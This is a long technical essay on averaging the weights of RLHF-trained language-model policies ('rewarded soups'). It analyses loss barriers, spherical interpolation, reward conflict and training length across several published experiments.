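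On Reuters news, scalarised training did better than the soup, with an area of 0.340 against 0.367 (smaller is better). On Reddit posts, the soup did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. These differences are about 8% and 1%, but the percentages depend on the choice of ideal point, because moving it further away adds the same area to both curves if they share their endpoints. The absolute differences, 0.027 and 0.010, would not change in that case, but they are hard to interpret because they are in units of one reward times the other.

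Either difference could be noise, because the language plots show only one run per reward. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues ran the training twice for each of two rewards. The results varied somewhat, but the mixtures stayed above the line in each pairing.

In a further test of the assistant task, they trained four policies, each on a different reward model, and averaged the policies' weights equally. They present the result as evidence that soups can balance more than two rewards. But the result covers only one of the many proportions in which the four policies could be mixed.

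They also checked whether the mixtures produced worse text in ways the reward models might miss. The main measure was perplexity, which reflects how poorly a separate language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the separate model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Broken or ungrammatical text usually has high perplexity. As λ changed, the perplexity of the news summaries moved gradually from one policy's level to the other's, both under GPT-2 (an older language model) and under a model that predicts masked words. The summaries printed for one article also stayed grammatical at every λ.

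The perplexity check is useful evidence because it doesn't rely on either of the two rewards. However, a fluent summary that gets the facts wrong can have low perplexity, and so can a repetitive one. The check would detect a mixture that produced nonsense, but probably not one that summarised less accurately.

### How demanding was the test?

Rame and colleagues took most of their settings from an existing codebase, halved the batch size to fit their hardware and lengthened the outputs. They did not choose these settings to avoid a barrier, but several of them would tend to keep one from appearing.

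The short training and low learning rate may have left the policies too close together for a deep dip to appear between them. Rame and colleagues doubled the training length for Reuters news and still found good mixtures, but even the longer run made only four passes over the data.

The outputs were also only 16 to 32 tokens long, or one or two sentences, so small errors had little room to accumulate. If averaging the weights gave a model a 0.1% chance per token of an error that spoils the answer, about 3% of 32-token answers would contain such an error, compared with 63% of 1,000-token answers. The 3% would be hard to notice in an average reward. A 32-token limit is particularly odd for Stack Exchange questions, where a good answer often needs an explanation and some code.

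Both policies in a pair also started from the same Alpaca-trained adapter, so the LoRA cross term should be small even if Rame and colleagues averaged the factors separately.

The choice of reward models is probably the biggest weakness. In three of the five tasks, both reward models score whether an answer is adequate, and they differ mainly in architecture and training procedure. Two such models will often agree, and when they do, the two policies learn much the same thing. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes a related criticism of this work, that its reward models mostly learned from the same data. The two summarisation tasks are a better test, because a short, cautious summary can be faithful without being complete, but both tasks use the same two reward models.

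It is also unclear how far the policies moved from the SFT model, since the KL setting only fixes the penalty for moving. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same first author, notes that earlier work on merging, including *Rewarded soups*, did not focus on KL as a measure of forgetting. If the policies in a pair had a very small KL from the SFT model, their mixtures would almost automatically resemble both of them.

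### A control with a single reward

*WARP* provides the kind of control described earlier, because it averages policies trained separately on the same reward.

The experiments use Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. Two policies start from the same SFT model and train on the same conversation prompts for 9,000 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.000001. Only the order of the prompts differs. The KL penalty is looser than usual because its reference is a moving average of the policy's own weights rather than the fixed SFT model. At each step, this average moves 1% of the way towards the current policy, so the policy can gradually move further from the SFT model.

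The method works with task vectors, which are the differences between trained weights and starting weights:

δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ and δ₂ = θ₂ − θ₀

Ramé and colleagues found that the angle Ω between the two task vectors was about 90° in most layers. They contrast this with an earlier study of supervised fine-tuning, which typically found angles between 40° and 80°. They suspect the difference arises because each policy in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, whereas supervised models all imitate the same ones.

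These two policies had perpendicular updates even though they were trained with the same reward model, so perpendicular updates in other results do not by themselves show that two rewards move a model in different directions.

Perpendicular updates do have a side effect on the mixtures. If both task vectors have length l, the straight mixture's task vector has length

l · √( 1 − 2(1 − cos Ω) · λ(1−λ) )

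At the midpoint, the distance from the initial weights is 0.87l for an angle of 60° and only 0.71l for 90°. Moving along the straight line between the models therefore partly undoes the training.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) avoids this by following an arc around the starting point:

θ_λ = θ₀ + [ sin((1−λ)Ω) / sin Ω ] · δ₁ + [ sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ] · δ₂

When Ω is 90° and λ is ½, each task vector has a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the mixture is the same distance from the starting point as the two policies are. Ramé and colleagues apply the formula to each of the model's 28 layers separately because the angle differs between layers. When they applied it to the full weights instead of the task vectors, the result was almost the same as with straight mixing, because the full weights of the two policies point in nearly the same direction.

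They plotted both reward and KL against λ, which is what a search for a barrier needs:

| | Reward along λ | KL from the SFT model along λ |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical mixing | Above both policies, highest at λ = 0.5 | Slightly higher |
| Straight mixing | Consistently lower than with spherical mixing | Much lower |

They report no barrier on either path. Reward is lower on the straight line, as one would expect if the mixture has moved less. Their proof that straight mixing lowers KL assumes that averaging weights is the same as averaging predictions. Because KL is convex, the averaged predictions can't have a higher KL than the weighted average of the two policies' KLs. The measured curve was consistent with this.

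If a soup of two policies trained on different rewards scores below the linear interpolation between their scores, spherical mixing at the same λ would help explain why. If the dip disappears, the soup probably lost reward because averaging shortened the update and moved the weights back towards the SFT model. If the dip remains, that explanation is less likely. But spherical mixing tests different weights, so a good result cannot prove that there is no barrier on the straight line between the two policies.

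If the angle is 90° in every layer, the midpoints of straight and spherical mixing lie in the same direction from the SFT model, but the spherical one is 1.41 times as far away. Ramé and colleagues ran a related test by moving the merged models to twice their distance from the starting point. The two methods then performed similarly at low KL, but spherical mixing still did better at high KL. Differences in angle between layers could explain the remaining gap.

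*WARP* also reports results along the line from the SFT model to the merged policy. The reward rose quickly at first and then flattened, so it stayed above the linear interpolation between its endpoint values, while the KL grew almost in proportion to the distance. This is not the line between two policies, but the result adds to the evidence that the region around a shared start is well behaved.

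The merged policies also did well by measures other than the reward model. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, a single policy scored 0.07 and the policy from the first round of the full *WARP* procedure scored 0.13, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). The higher score makes it less likely that the merged policies got high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model, although the advantage is small.

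*WARP* is an imperfect control for the LLaMA experiments because it uses a different model, a different algorithm and much longer training. An ideal control would train two LLaMA policies on the completeness reward using Rame and colleagues' training method, then compare the line between their weights with the line between the completeness and faithfulness policies. The *WARP* paper mentions that its method can handle different objectives, but its main experiments all use one reward.

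### Preferences that differ more

Jang and colleagues designed their rewards to be different from the start. They began with Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, and defined six preferences in three opposed pairs:

- answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, or answers for an expert
- concise or informative answers
- friendly or unfriendly answers

Jang and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to compare pairs of answers from a larger model, Tulu-30B, and choose the one that better fitted each preference. The reward models also learned to rank answers that fitted the preference above neutral ones, and neutral ones above answers that violated it. The team then trained one policy per preference, using PPO and LoRA, with a single pass over 10,000 prompts.

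A simulated user picks one preference from each of three pairs, which gives eight combinations, and the method merges the three matching policies. It therefore never merges directly opposed policies, such as a friendly one and an unfriendly one. The merged preferences may still conflict somewhat, since it is hard to be both informative and easy for a child to follow.

The judges compared answers from two methods on each of the three preferences, and the method that won on more of them won the comparison. Win rates exclude ties. GPT-4 judged 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, and human crowdworkers judged 240.

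The merged policies improved on the model they started from, plain Tulu-7B, winning 60% of decided comparisons according to GPT-4 and about 61% according to the human judges. However, the prompts for plain Tulu-7B did not include the user's preferences. A fairer baseline is to state the preferences in the prompt, without further training. Against that baseline, the merged policies won 55% according to GPT-4. The human figure is less certain because the paper reports 62.5% in its main results, but the counts in its appendix give 55%.

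Jang and colleagues also trained one policy on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. This resembles scalarised training but gives a single model that can follow every combination. GPT-4 slightly favoured the merged policies, which won 53% of decided comparisons, while the human judges favoured the jointly trained policy, which won 56%. If the comparisons are independent, these results are about 1.1 and 1.5 standard errors from an even split, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is better.

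Merging had an advantage when the number of preferences grew. Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They had to retrain the joint policy on all 16, whereas merging required training only two new policies. In this test, the merged policies won 59% of comparisons, excluding ties, with GPT-4 as the judge.

None of this measures a barrier. The comparisons leave out the individual policies, so there are no endpoint scores to draw a chord between, and they include only one merged model per combination, with no sweep over λ. If friendliness fell sharply when the friendly policy was merged with two others, the merged model could still win overall by doing well on the other two preferences. Jang and colleagues also chose their training checkpoints by average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for the final comparisons, which could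 make the methods that went through this selection look better than they are.

Some printed answers from merged policies contain garbled words. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one merged policy called it a "herblmdal plant", and others wrote "herbcaceous". Merging may have caused these errors, but PPO alone can also produce odd text, and so can a model of this size. The separate policies' answers to the same question would help distinguish these explanations. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of the chosen preferences, the merged policies did about as well as plain Tulu-7B, so any damage was not severe on average.

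### Evidence from newer models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no report of a barrier between language models trained on different reward models, and no newer experiment that repeats the LLaMA test with longer answers and plots each reward against λ. The lack of reported barriers is weak evidence that none exist, because few people seem to have looked for them, and researchers who propose merging methods have more reason to publish successes than failures.

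The nearest recent experiments compare training methods instead of reward models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* interpolated between a model tuned with evolution strategies and one tuned with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. It tested points along the line between the two models at several stages as they learned a series of tasks. Accuracy stayed close to the chord or above it on every task. Both models were trained to do well on the same tasks, so this is closer to *WARP*'s control than to a test of two rewards.

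*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* is the only recent paper covered here that claims a barrier. It compares copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B trained on the same maths solutions with different methods. The reported barrier, mentioned earlier, is on the line between the RIFT and DPO models. RIFT weights each training example by its reward.

The reported losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 may not exceed the chord. The last is the DPO model's loss, and the RIFT model's was 2.25. If the three values belong to mixtures that are 50%, 75% and 100% DPO, the chord would be at 5.4, 7.0 and 8.6. The first loss would then be well below the chord and the other two almost exactly on it, so there would be no barrier.

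The accuracies confirm that this loss is a poor measure of ability. The DPO model had the highest loss but the best accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, at 93.5% against 87–88% for the other offline methods. Plain supervised fine-tuning and an offline version of GRPO had almost identical accuracies despite losses of 2.06 and 4.93. Measuring each mixture's accuracy on the problems would be a much better test of the line between RIFT and DPO.

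The same paper supports the earlier point about perpendicular updates with results from supervised fine-tuning. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds had a cosine similarity between 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The similarity was low mostly because each run started with a different random A matrix in its adapter. Yet the loss at the midpoint rose by only 0.004. This weakens the paper's claim that online GRPO, which trains on the model's own answers, leaves the region shared by the supervised models. The main evidence for that claim is that GRPO's update is almost perpendicular to theirs, which by itself does not imply a barrier.

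*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tests two objectives more directly, though not in a language model. It interpolates between a "realistic" and an "adversarial" version of a motion-generation model, and reports rewards above the straight line between those of the two versions.

*PoEM* does use language models trained on different rewards, but it combines their predictions instead of their weights. It measured how many independent directions 20 policies trained with a form of GRPO vary in, using the effective rank:

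exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation along the i-th main direction. If two directions each account for half of the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, it is about 1.4. The policies had a lower effective rank than the rewards that produced them, so different rewards led partly to the same changes in behaviour. In another experiment, *PoEM* combined policies trained on smaller reward models to predict the result of training on one with 8 billion weights. All these policies shared a reference model with 0.6 billion weights.

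This is encouraging for rewarded soups, because policies that change in similar ways should be easier to combine. But the finding is about the policies' log-probabilities, and two networks can make similar changes to their outputs through quite different changes to their weights. Averaging the weights of those 20 policies and scoring the mixtures on each reward would test for barriers with fairly little compute, since the policies are already trained.

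## Does conflict between the rewards break the line?

Most of the reward models in the LLaMA experiments rewarded similar qualities in an answer. Rame and colleagues expected soups to do worse when the rewards conflict more. They concluded from their experiments that soups do better against scalarised training when the rewards are more alike, and that fully opposed rewards would probably give worse results. Later papers used soups as a baseline for conflicting rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The soups usually did worse than the other training methods, but this can happen without a loss barrier.

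### The evidence from captioning

Rame and colleagues took a network that already captioned photographs well and fine-tuned copies of it on different automatic scores, each of which compares the network's caption with human ones. BLEU1 measures how many of the caption's words also appear in the human captions, and BLEU4 extends this to runs of up to four words. ROUGE measures how much of the human captions the network's caption covers. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches.

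Two scores were judged similar if training on one also raised the other. METEOR was the outlier, because training on it lowered the other scores.

| Pair of rewards | Similarity | Soup against scalarised training |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU4 and ROUGE | Highest | Soup clearly better |
| BLEU1 and ROUGE | Lower | Equal (hypervolume of 0.140 for both) |
| BLEU1 and METEOR | Lowest | Scalarised training better |

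The order fits Rame and colleagues' claim, but with only three pairs, chance alone would give this order one time in six. Image generation gave a similar pattern. Soups beat scalarised training with two rewards for attractive images, but lost when a third reward was added for images that a detector rates as safe. This third reward tended to favour low-quality images.

Another experiment by Rame and colleagues fits the claim less well. They trained three copies of a network to find the object in a picture that a phrase describes, one each for small, medium and large objects. Training on small objects made the network worse at large ones, so these rewards do conflict. An equal mixture of the three copies did about as well as the starting network, and so did scalarised training, apparently because the conflict left little room for improvement.

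The trend may also arise more because similar rewards help soups than because conflicting rewards hurt them. Rame and colleagues suggest that soups sometimes beat scalarised training because averaging weights cancels some of the noise in each run. This benefit is probably largest when both runs learn nearly the same thing.

### Distance or curvature?

Rame and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend. One is that opposed rewards push the policies further apart in weight space, so the line between them is more likely to leave the region of good models. The other is that conflict makes the rewards' curvatures more unequal, which loosens Lemma 3's bound on the soup's shortfall.

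These explanations predict different failures. Extra distance could put a mixture below the chord, or even below both endpoints. Unequal curvatures cannot do either in the quadratic case, but they can make a soup worse than scalarised training. In the METEOR result, the soup did worse than scalarised training, so unequal curvatures alone could explain it, with no barrier anywhere on the line.

Conflict also probably does not make the curvatures more unequal. The curvature ratio M in the lemma does not depend on the direction in which each reward moves a given weight. For example, two quadratic rewards of identical shape whose maxima are far apart conflict strongly, but M is 1 and the best soup is optimal.

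A soup can also fall short of scalarised training when the rewards don't conflict. In the extreme case of the earlier two-weight example, one reward depends only on weight a, the other only on weight b, and each run changes only its own weight. A single model could have the best value of both weights, so scalarised training could get 100% of both policies' gains, but the even soup still gets only 75% of each. Unrelated rewards can therefore be worse for a soup than opposed ones, at least relative to scalarised training.

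### What happens when the rewards are exact opposites?

The rewards conflict most when one is the other with its sign reversed. If both runs take one gradient step of the same size from the SFT model, they move in opposite directions, and their midpoint is the SFT model. Scalarised training with equal weights also stays there, because the two rewards cancel and only the KL penalty remains. So at the start of training, the line between the two models passes through a working model even when the rewards conflict completely, though this symmetry may not last in longer runs.

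A mixture can still be below the chord in this case. In the earlier example with answers A and B, exactly opposed rewards would produce the log-odds of 2 and −6 from an SFT model with log-odds of −2. The midpoint is 32 percentage points below the chord on one reward and 32 points above it on the other. It is also the best policy for the equally weighted sum of the two rewards, given the KL penalty.

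Plotting one reward against the other would be useless here, because R₂ is always −R₁ and so every possible model lies on the same straight line. Even a mixture that produced nonsense would lie on it, so only a separate measure of quality could detect the problem.

### How much distance can conflict add?

Rame and colleagues offer the distance explanation as an intuition, without measurements. If both updates have length l and the angle between them is Ω, the squared distance between the policies is 2l²(1 − cos Ω), which suggests how large the effect could be.

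| Angle between the updates | Squared distance between the policies | Midpoint's distance from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 × l² | 0.87 l |
| 90° | 2 × l² | 0.71 l |
| 120° | 3 × l² | 0.50 l |
| 180° | 4 × l² | 0 |

The *WARP* experiments found angles of about 90° between the updates of two policies trained on the *same* reward. Conflict between rewards could widen the angle to at most 180°, which would at most double the squared distance D² between the policies. If the curvature limit κ stays the same, the earlier limit on how far a mixture can fall below the chord, κD²/8 at the midpoint, would also at most double. Doubling the length of both updates would quadruple that limit.

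The real effect of conflict on distance may be much smaller. Suppose each update is the sum of a part determined by the reward and a part that comes from randomness in training. Two runs on the same reward share the first part, so an angle close to 90° between their updates implies that the reward-driven part makes up little of the squared length. If it makes up 5%, two runs on the same reward would be at an angle of about 87°, and two runs whose reward-driven parts were exactly opposite would be at about 93°. The squared distance between the opposed runs would be only about 10% greater than between the runs on the same reward.

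This calculation assumes that the random parts are perpendicular and that reversing a reward reverses its part of the update. It also does not estimate curvature. If the reward-driven part is small but accounts for most of the change in behaviour, κ might be much larger along a line between opposed policies.

A direct test would train two policies on helpfulness with different seeds and a third on harmlessness, then compare the distances and angles.

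### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most clearly when someone asks for help with something dangerous, because a detailed answer would be helpful but harmful. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found signs of this conflict inside reward models. They trained some models on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both, and the combined models frequently did worse than the specialised ones. They also found that neurons promoting one of the two behaviours often suppressed the other.

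This is good evidence that the two goals are in tension, but it concerns reward models rather than the policies trained on them. Scalarised training can avoid the weakness of a combined reward model by adding the scores of two specialised reward models.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful comparison for policies. Its method writes the desired scores into the prompt and needs only supervised fine-tuning. As baselines, Yang, Pan and colleagues trained soups and scalarised policies from Llama-2 7B, using PPO and LoRA after supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers. They tested harmlessness paired with helpfulness, and humour paired with helpfulness.

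For each pair, they evaluated soups at 11 values of λ and trained scalarised policies with five different weightings, scoring every model on 2,000 test prompts. Scalarised training consistently beat the soups on both pairs. The two training runs for the soups took 623 GPU hours, while the five scalarised runs took 1,477.

Yang and colleagues had a reason to want their own method to beat both baselines, but no obvious reason to favour one baseline over the other, which makes this comparison between the baselines more trustworthy than most. The gap is informative only in the middle of the range of reward weights. When all the weight is on one reward, both baselines train on the same objective, so any difference would come from variation between runs.

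Rame and colleagues also trained assistants on prompts from this dataset, but with rewards that mostly agreed. Their soup matched scalarised training at the one weighting they tested. Conflict between the rewards could explain why the results differ, but so could several other experimental settings.

| | Rame and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Adequacy of the answer, for both | Harmlessness or humour, each with helpfulness |
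| Starting model | LLaMA-7b, tuned on Alpaca | Llama-2 7B, tuned on preferred answers |
| KL setting | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.000014 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 8 |
| Answer length | 16 to 32 tokens | 128 tokens in testing |
| Soup against scalarised training | Equal | Worse |

The batch size may matter a great deal. If each run made one pass over all 160,000 prompts in the dataset, Yang and colleagues' policies trained on 20,000 batches, while Rame and colleagues' trained on 1,250. With more updates, two policies can move further apart, whether or not their rewards conflict. Yang and colleagues' answers were also at least four times as long, so errors could accumulate over more tokens.

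The result for humour is another reason to doubt that conflict is the whole explanation. Humour and helpfulness don't obviously oppose each other, since a joke can accompany a useful answer. They may well depend on different weights, in which case averaging would dilute both updates, as in the example with weights a and b.

It would help if papers reported how strongly their rewards agree. In a separate experiment on this dataset, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the scores of two versions of one reward model, trained on very similar data. Rame and colleagues used the newer version in their assistant task with another reward model from the same developers, so their rewards probably agreed fairly well too. The same statistic for helpfulness and harmlessness would show how much more those two conflict. An average correlation could still hide strong conflict on a small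 share of prompts, such as dangerous ones.

### Completeness against faithfulness

The summarisation rewards in the LLaMA experiments also conflict. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) explains why similar rewards conflict, though it computes them directly instead of learning them from human judgements. A coverage reward encourages adding content to a summary, while a faithfulness reward penalises content that is not in the reference text. A longer summary therefore tends to score higher on coverage but risks scoring lower on faithfulness.

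Yang and colleagues repeated this test on Reddit posts with Llama-2 7B, apparently using the same two reward models as Rame and colleagues. They found it hard to improve faithfulness with either soups or scalarised policies. They trace the problem to supervised fine-tuning, which had made the model less faithful than the original Llama-2 before reinforcement learning began. Both kinds of policy start from that fine-tuned model, so averaging the weights didn't necessarily cause a soup's low faithfulness score.

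In the summaries that Rame and colleagues printed for a news article about mob killings in Malawi, length changes along the line. The policy trained on completeness wrote 24 words before reaching the length limit, and the policy trained on faithfulness wrote nine.

From λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.8, the summaries also say that the mobs arrested suspected vampires. Neither original policy's summary mentions arrests. At λ = 0.9, the authorities arrest suspected members, which seems more likely, so the mixtures in between may have gotten wrong who arrested whom. A single article is weak evidence, and ordinary models make such mistakes too. But the perplexity check could not detect this kind of error, so the faithfulness scores for these summaries would be worth seeing.

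### Soups trained without reinforcement learning

In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a soup of policies trained with DPO, so their results are less direct evidence about RLHF. They used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompts are meant to provoke unsafe answers, which should make these two goals conflict more than they do on everyday questions. In the test that included soups, they replaced the human preferences with those of two existing reward models, then used the same reward models to score the policies.

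Zhou and colleagues compared the soup with their own method, MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation), a form of scalarised training that trains one policy for each weighting of the rewards without reinforcement learning. MODPO consistently beat the soup under both a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) and a stronger one (β = 0.5). It also beat a simpler method that trains a single policy with DPO on both sets of preferences and weights the two losses.

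The simpler alternative would be the best baseline for the soup, because both use ordinary DPO on the same data. Zhou and colleagues don't rank the two in their discussion. MODPO beat both, so weight averaging alone can't explain its advantage over the soup.

The first training step suggests another cause. When DPO training starts, swapping the labels on a pair of answers reverses the gradient from that pair. If answer A is more helpful and answer B is safer, the helpfulness and harmlessness runs get exactly opposite gradients on that pair. These gradients cancel in an even soup and in a single run that weights both losses equally.

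The cancellation ignores how large the differences are. If answer A is far more helpful and only slightly less safe, the sum of the rewards should favour A, but the two labels still cancel. MODPO adds a margin to the loss based on how much the answers differ on the other reward, which could explain part of its advantage over both alternatives. PPO uses the numerical scores directly, so soups of PPO policies don't have this problem.

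The same reasoning roughly links how often the rewards disagree to the angle between the two models' first updates. Suppose the rewards disagree about a fraction q of the pairs, and the gradients from different pairs are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine of the angle is then 1 − 2q, so the angle is 60° if the rewards disagree on a quarter of the pairs and 90° if they disagree on half. It exceeds 90° only if they disagree more often than they agree. Real gradients overlap, so these figures are only illustrative, but anyone with both sets of labels could check the prediction after a single training step.

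### Are any of these failures barriers?

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general criticism of soups. Their training never includes an intermediate preference, so nothing ensures that the mixtures are optimal. *Panacea* instead trains a single model on randomly chosen weightings and builds the weighting into its LoRA update. The paper reports that this method consistently outperformed the baselines on measures including hypervolume and how evenly the models are spread along the front.

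The objection is correct, but it concerns optimality rather than barriers. Uneven spread is even weaker evidence of a barrier, because trying more values of λ can fill a gap in a soup's front as long as the rewards change smoothly there.

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) makes the stronger claim that large differences between the separate policies can leave the merged policy performing poorly on all objectives. This could mean that the merged policy scores below both endpoints, which would be a true barrier. But the claim is part of a general comparison between soups and scalarised training, and the paper does not link it to a measured drop along the line.

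The clearest failures are therefore losses to methods that train for the compromise directly. Yang and colleagues showed this for reinforcement learning, and Zhou and colleagues for DPO. Neither result establishes that a mixture scored below the chord between the endpoints' scores, let alone below both endpoints. Both groups also chose the settings for the soups they compared against, and may have tuned them less carefully than their own methods.

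Plotting only the results on a front can hide the more serious failures. Zhou and colleagues did this to make their plots easier to read. Suppose the two policies score (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0), and the even mixture scores (0.1, 0.1). Both policies beat the mixture on both rewards, so it would not be on the front or in the plot. The reader would see a gap, or a front with fewer points, where the barrier was.

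Yang and colleagues' plots are more useful here because they label each point with its weighting. For a soup, that weighting is λ, so one could plot the 11 models' scores on each reward separately against λ. With 2,000 prompts per model, the estimated distance from the chord at the midpoint would have a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations of the reward. That is precise enough to reveal a fairly small dip between helpfulness and harmlessness in this pair of runs, without training any new models.

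## How do training length and learning rate change the barrier?

Yang and colleagues' soups may have lost to scalarised training because their policies trained on many more batches than those in *Rewarded soups*, rather than because their rewards conflicted more. Only *Rewarded soups* seems to have tested the effect of training length directly. Rame and colleagues doubled the training for news summaries, as mentioned earlier, and also for image captioning, from six passes over the data to twelve. They plotted the soups' rewards at several stages and found good results throughout. They concluded that a shared pretrained start is the only condition for linear connectivity.

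For language models, the result supports the weaker conclusion that four passes over the data were not too many for the news-summary policies. Doubling the training is also a mild test, judging by the earlier limit on how far a mixture can fall below the chord (κD²/8 at the midpoint). If both policies keep moving in the same directions, D doubles and the limit quadruples. If their movement is mostly random, D grows by a factor of about 1.4 and the limit doubles. A limit of 0.01 after two passes would therefore be between 0.02 and 0.04 after four, if κ stays the same. A dip that small would be hard to see in a plot of one reward against the other.

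### Longer training with labelled examples

Much longer runs exist, but they use supervised fine-tuning. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5-base, a fairly small language model from Google. Their two main tasks were MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and ReCoRD, a reading test. They trained each pair for 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 steps, tested 24 mixtures along the line between the two copies and averaged the results over three repeats.

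When they trained all the weights, they found no significant drop at any of these lengths. It made no difference whether the two copies saw the data in a different order or started with different random noise added to the pretrained weights. On MNLI, the best mixture of two copies trained with different data orders was slightly more accurate than the better copy at every length:

| Training steps | Best mixture | Better of the two copies |
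|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85.97% | 85.85% |
| 30,000 | 87.36% | 87.29% |
| 50,000 | 87.88% | 87.52% |

Qin and colleagues chose the mixture on one set of examples and scored it on another, but they chose the better individual copy by its test score. The comparison therefore slightly favours the individual copies. The differences are small, but there is no sign that longer training made the mixtures worse.

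However, the copies were still improving at 50,000 steps, so these runs don't test what happens when training continues past the point where it helps.

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how far a model's weights have moved, because step sizes vary. *Rewarded soups* uses the Adam optimiser, which usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is therefore a rough upper limit on how far any one weight can move.

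| Experiment | Learning rate | Steps | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WARP*, two runs on one reward | 0.000001 | 9,000 | 0.009 |
| Rame and colleagues, assistant task | 0.000014 | 1,250 | 0.018 |
| Yang and colleagues, assistant tasks | 0.00001 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
| Qin and colleagues, longest MNLI runs | 0.00005 | 50,000 | 2.5 |

These figures assume one pass over the data for the two assistant experiments, one update per batch, a constant learning rate and an optimiser that behaves like Adam. They also mix LoRA runs with full fine-tuning, and the same change in a trained parameter affects the model differently in each. Despite training for 9,000 steps, the *WARP* policies could have moved only about half as far as the assistant policies in *Rewarded soups*. Yang and colleagues' policies could have moved about 11 times as far as the *Rewarded soups* assistant policies.

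### When the trained parts start differently

Qin and colleagues got worse results with adapters, small trainable modules inserted into the frozen network. The adapters had 2.38% as many trainable weights as the full model. When two copies differed only in data order, accuracy dropped slightly near the midpoint between them. When the adapters also started from different random weights, accuracy dropped a lot, and longer training sometimes made the drop larger.

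This is probably the problem of unordered units again. Pretraining gives the frozen network's units settled roles, but a new adapter's units have none, so two randomly initialized adapters resemble two small networks trained from scratch. Sharing a pretrained model is not enough to avoid a barrier if the trainable weights start out different. The policies in *Rewarded soups* avoided this problem because both policies in each pair started from the same Alpaca-trained adapter. A team that starts each RLHF run with a new random LoRA adapter doesn't get this benefit, at least if it averages the LoRA factors separately, which introduces the cross term.

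Qin and colleagues also paired an adapter trained for 50,000 steps with one trained for between 10,000 and 40,000. Connectivity got worse as the difference in training length grew. They present this as a general finding in the main text, but in the detailed results it applies only to adapters, and fully fine-tuned copies stayed connected. Even for adapters, the evidence is hard to interpret because the one with less training presumably also has lower accuracy, so part of the apparent drop along the path may just be the difference in accuracy between the two endpoints.

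The result matters for reward-tuned policies because developers often stop each run when its reward stops improving, which may happen at different times for the two rewards.

Distance doesn't explain the adapter result well. Qin and colleagues found that the distance between equally trained copies grew with training, and they suggest that the copies eventually get far enough apart to cross the edge of a basin. But the distance also grew in full fine-tuning, where the copies stayed connected. Also, an adapter trained for 10,000 steps has moved less from its start than one trained for 40,000, so it should normally be closer to the 50,000-step adapter. If distance were the main cause, the pairs with the most unequal training should have connected better.

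### Different tasks and longer pretraining

In the experiment most similar to fine-tuning on two reward models, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on MNLI and another on ANLI, a harder dataset for the same task. As they moved the weights in a straight line from the first copy to the second, accuracy fell almost steadily on MNLI and rose almost steadily on ANLI. No mixture failed in the most serious way, by doing much worse than both copies on either dataset, but some could still have been below the chord, the straight line between the two copies' accuracies.

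With less similar tasks, the result depended on how long the model was pretrained. Qin and colleagues retrained RoBERTa, another language model, from scratch and saved copies along the way. From each copy, they fine-tuned one model on MNLI and one on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. Each fine-tuned model did about as well as random guessing on the other's task. But the range of mixtures that did well on both tasks generally widened with more pretraining. After 60,000 steps of pretraining, no mixture did badly on both tasks.

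More pretraining also reduced the drop when both copies learned MNLI from different random starts. In full fine-tuning, the drop disappeared once pretraining had passed 6,250 steps, which Qin and colleagues put at about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT, an older language model. Any model developers now use for RLHF has had far more pretraining, so a barrier between two such models would more likely come from their training after the split.

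### Training past the optimum

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) deliberately trained models for too long. They started from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights and trained five copies of each, called experts, on maths, code, following instructions, multilingual text and safety. Each expert learned from 10,000 examples using LoRA, with a constant learning rate of 0.0002. They found the step at which each expert had the lowest loss on held-out examples, and saved versions trained for between a quarter and five times that many steps.

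Kozodoi and colleagues measured the average loss barrier between pairs of experts. It rose steadily as training continued but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimal training length. They consider this moderate and suggest that LoRA keeps the experts in the region around the pretrained model.

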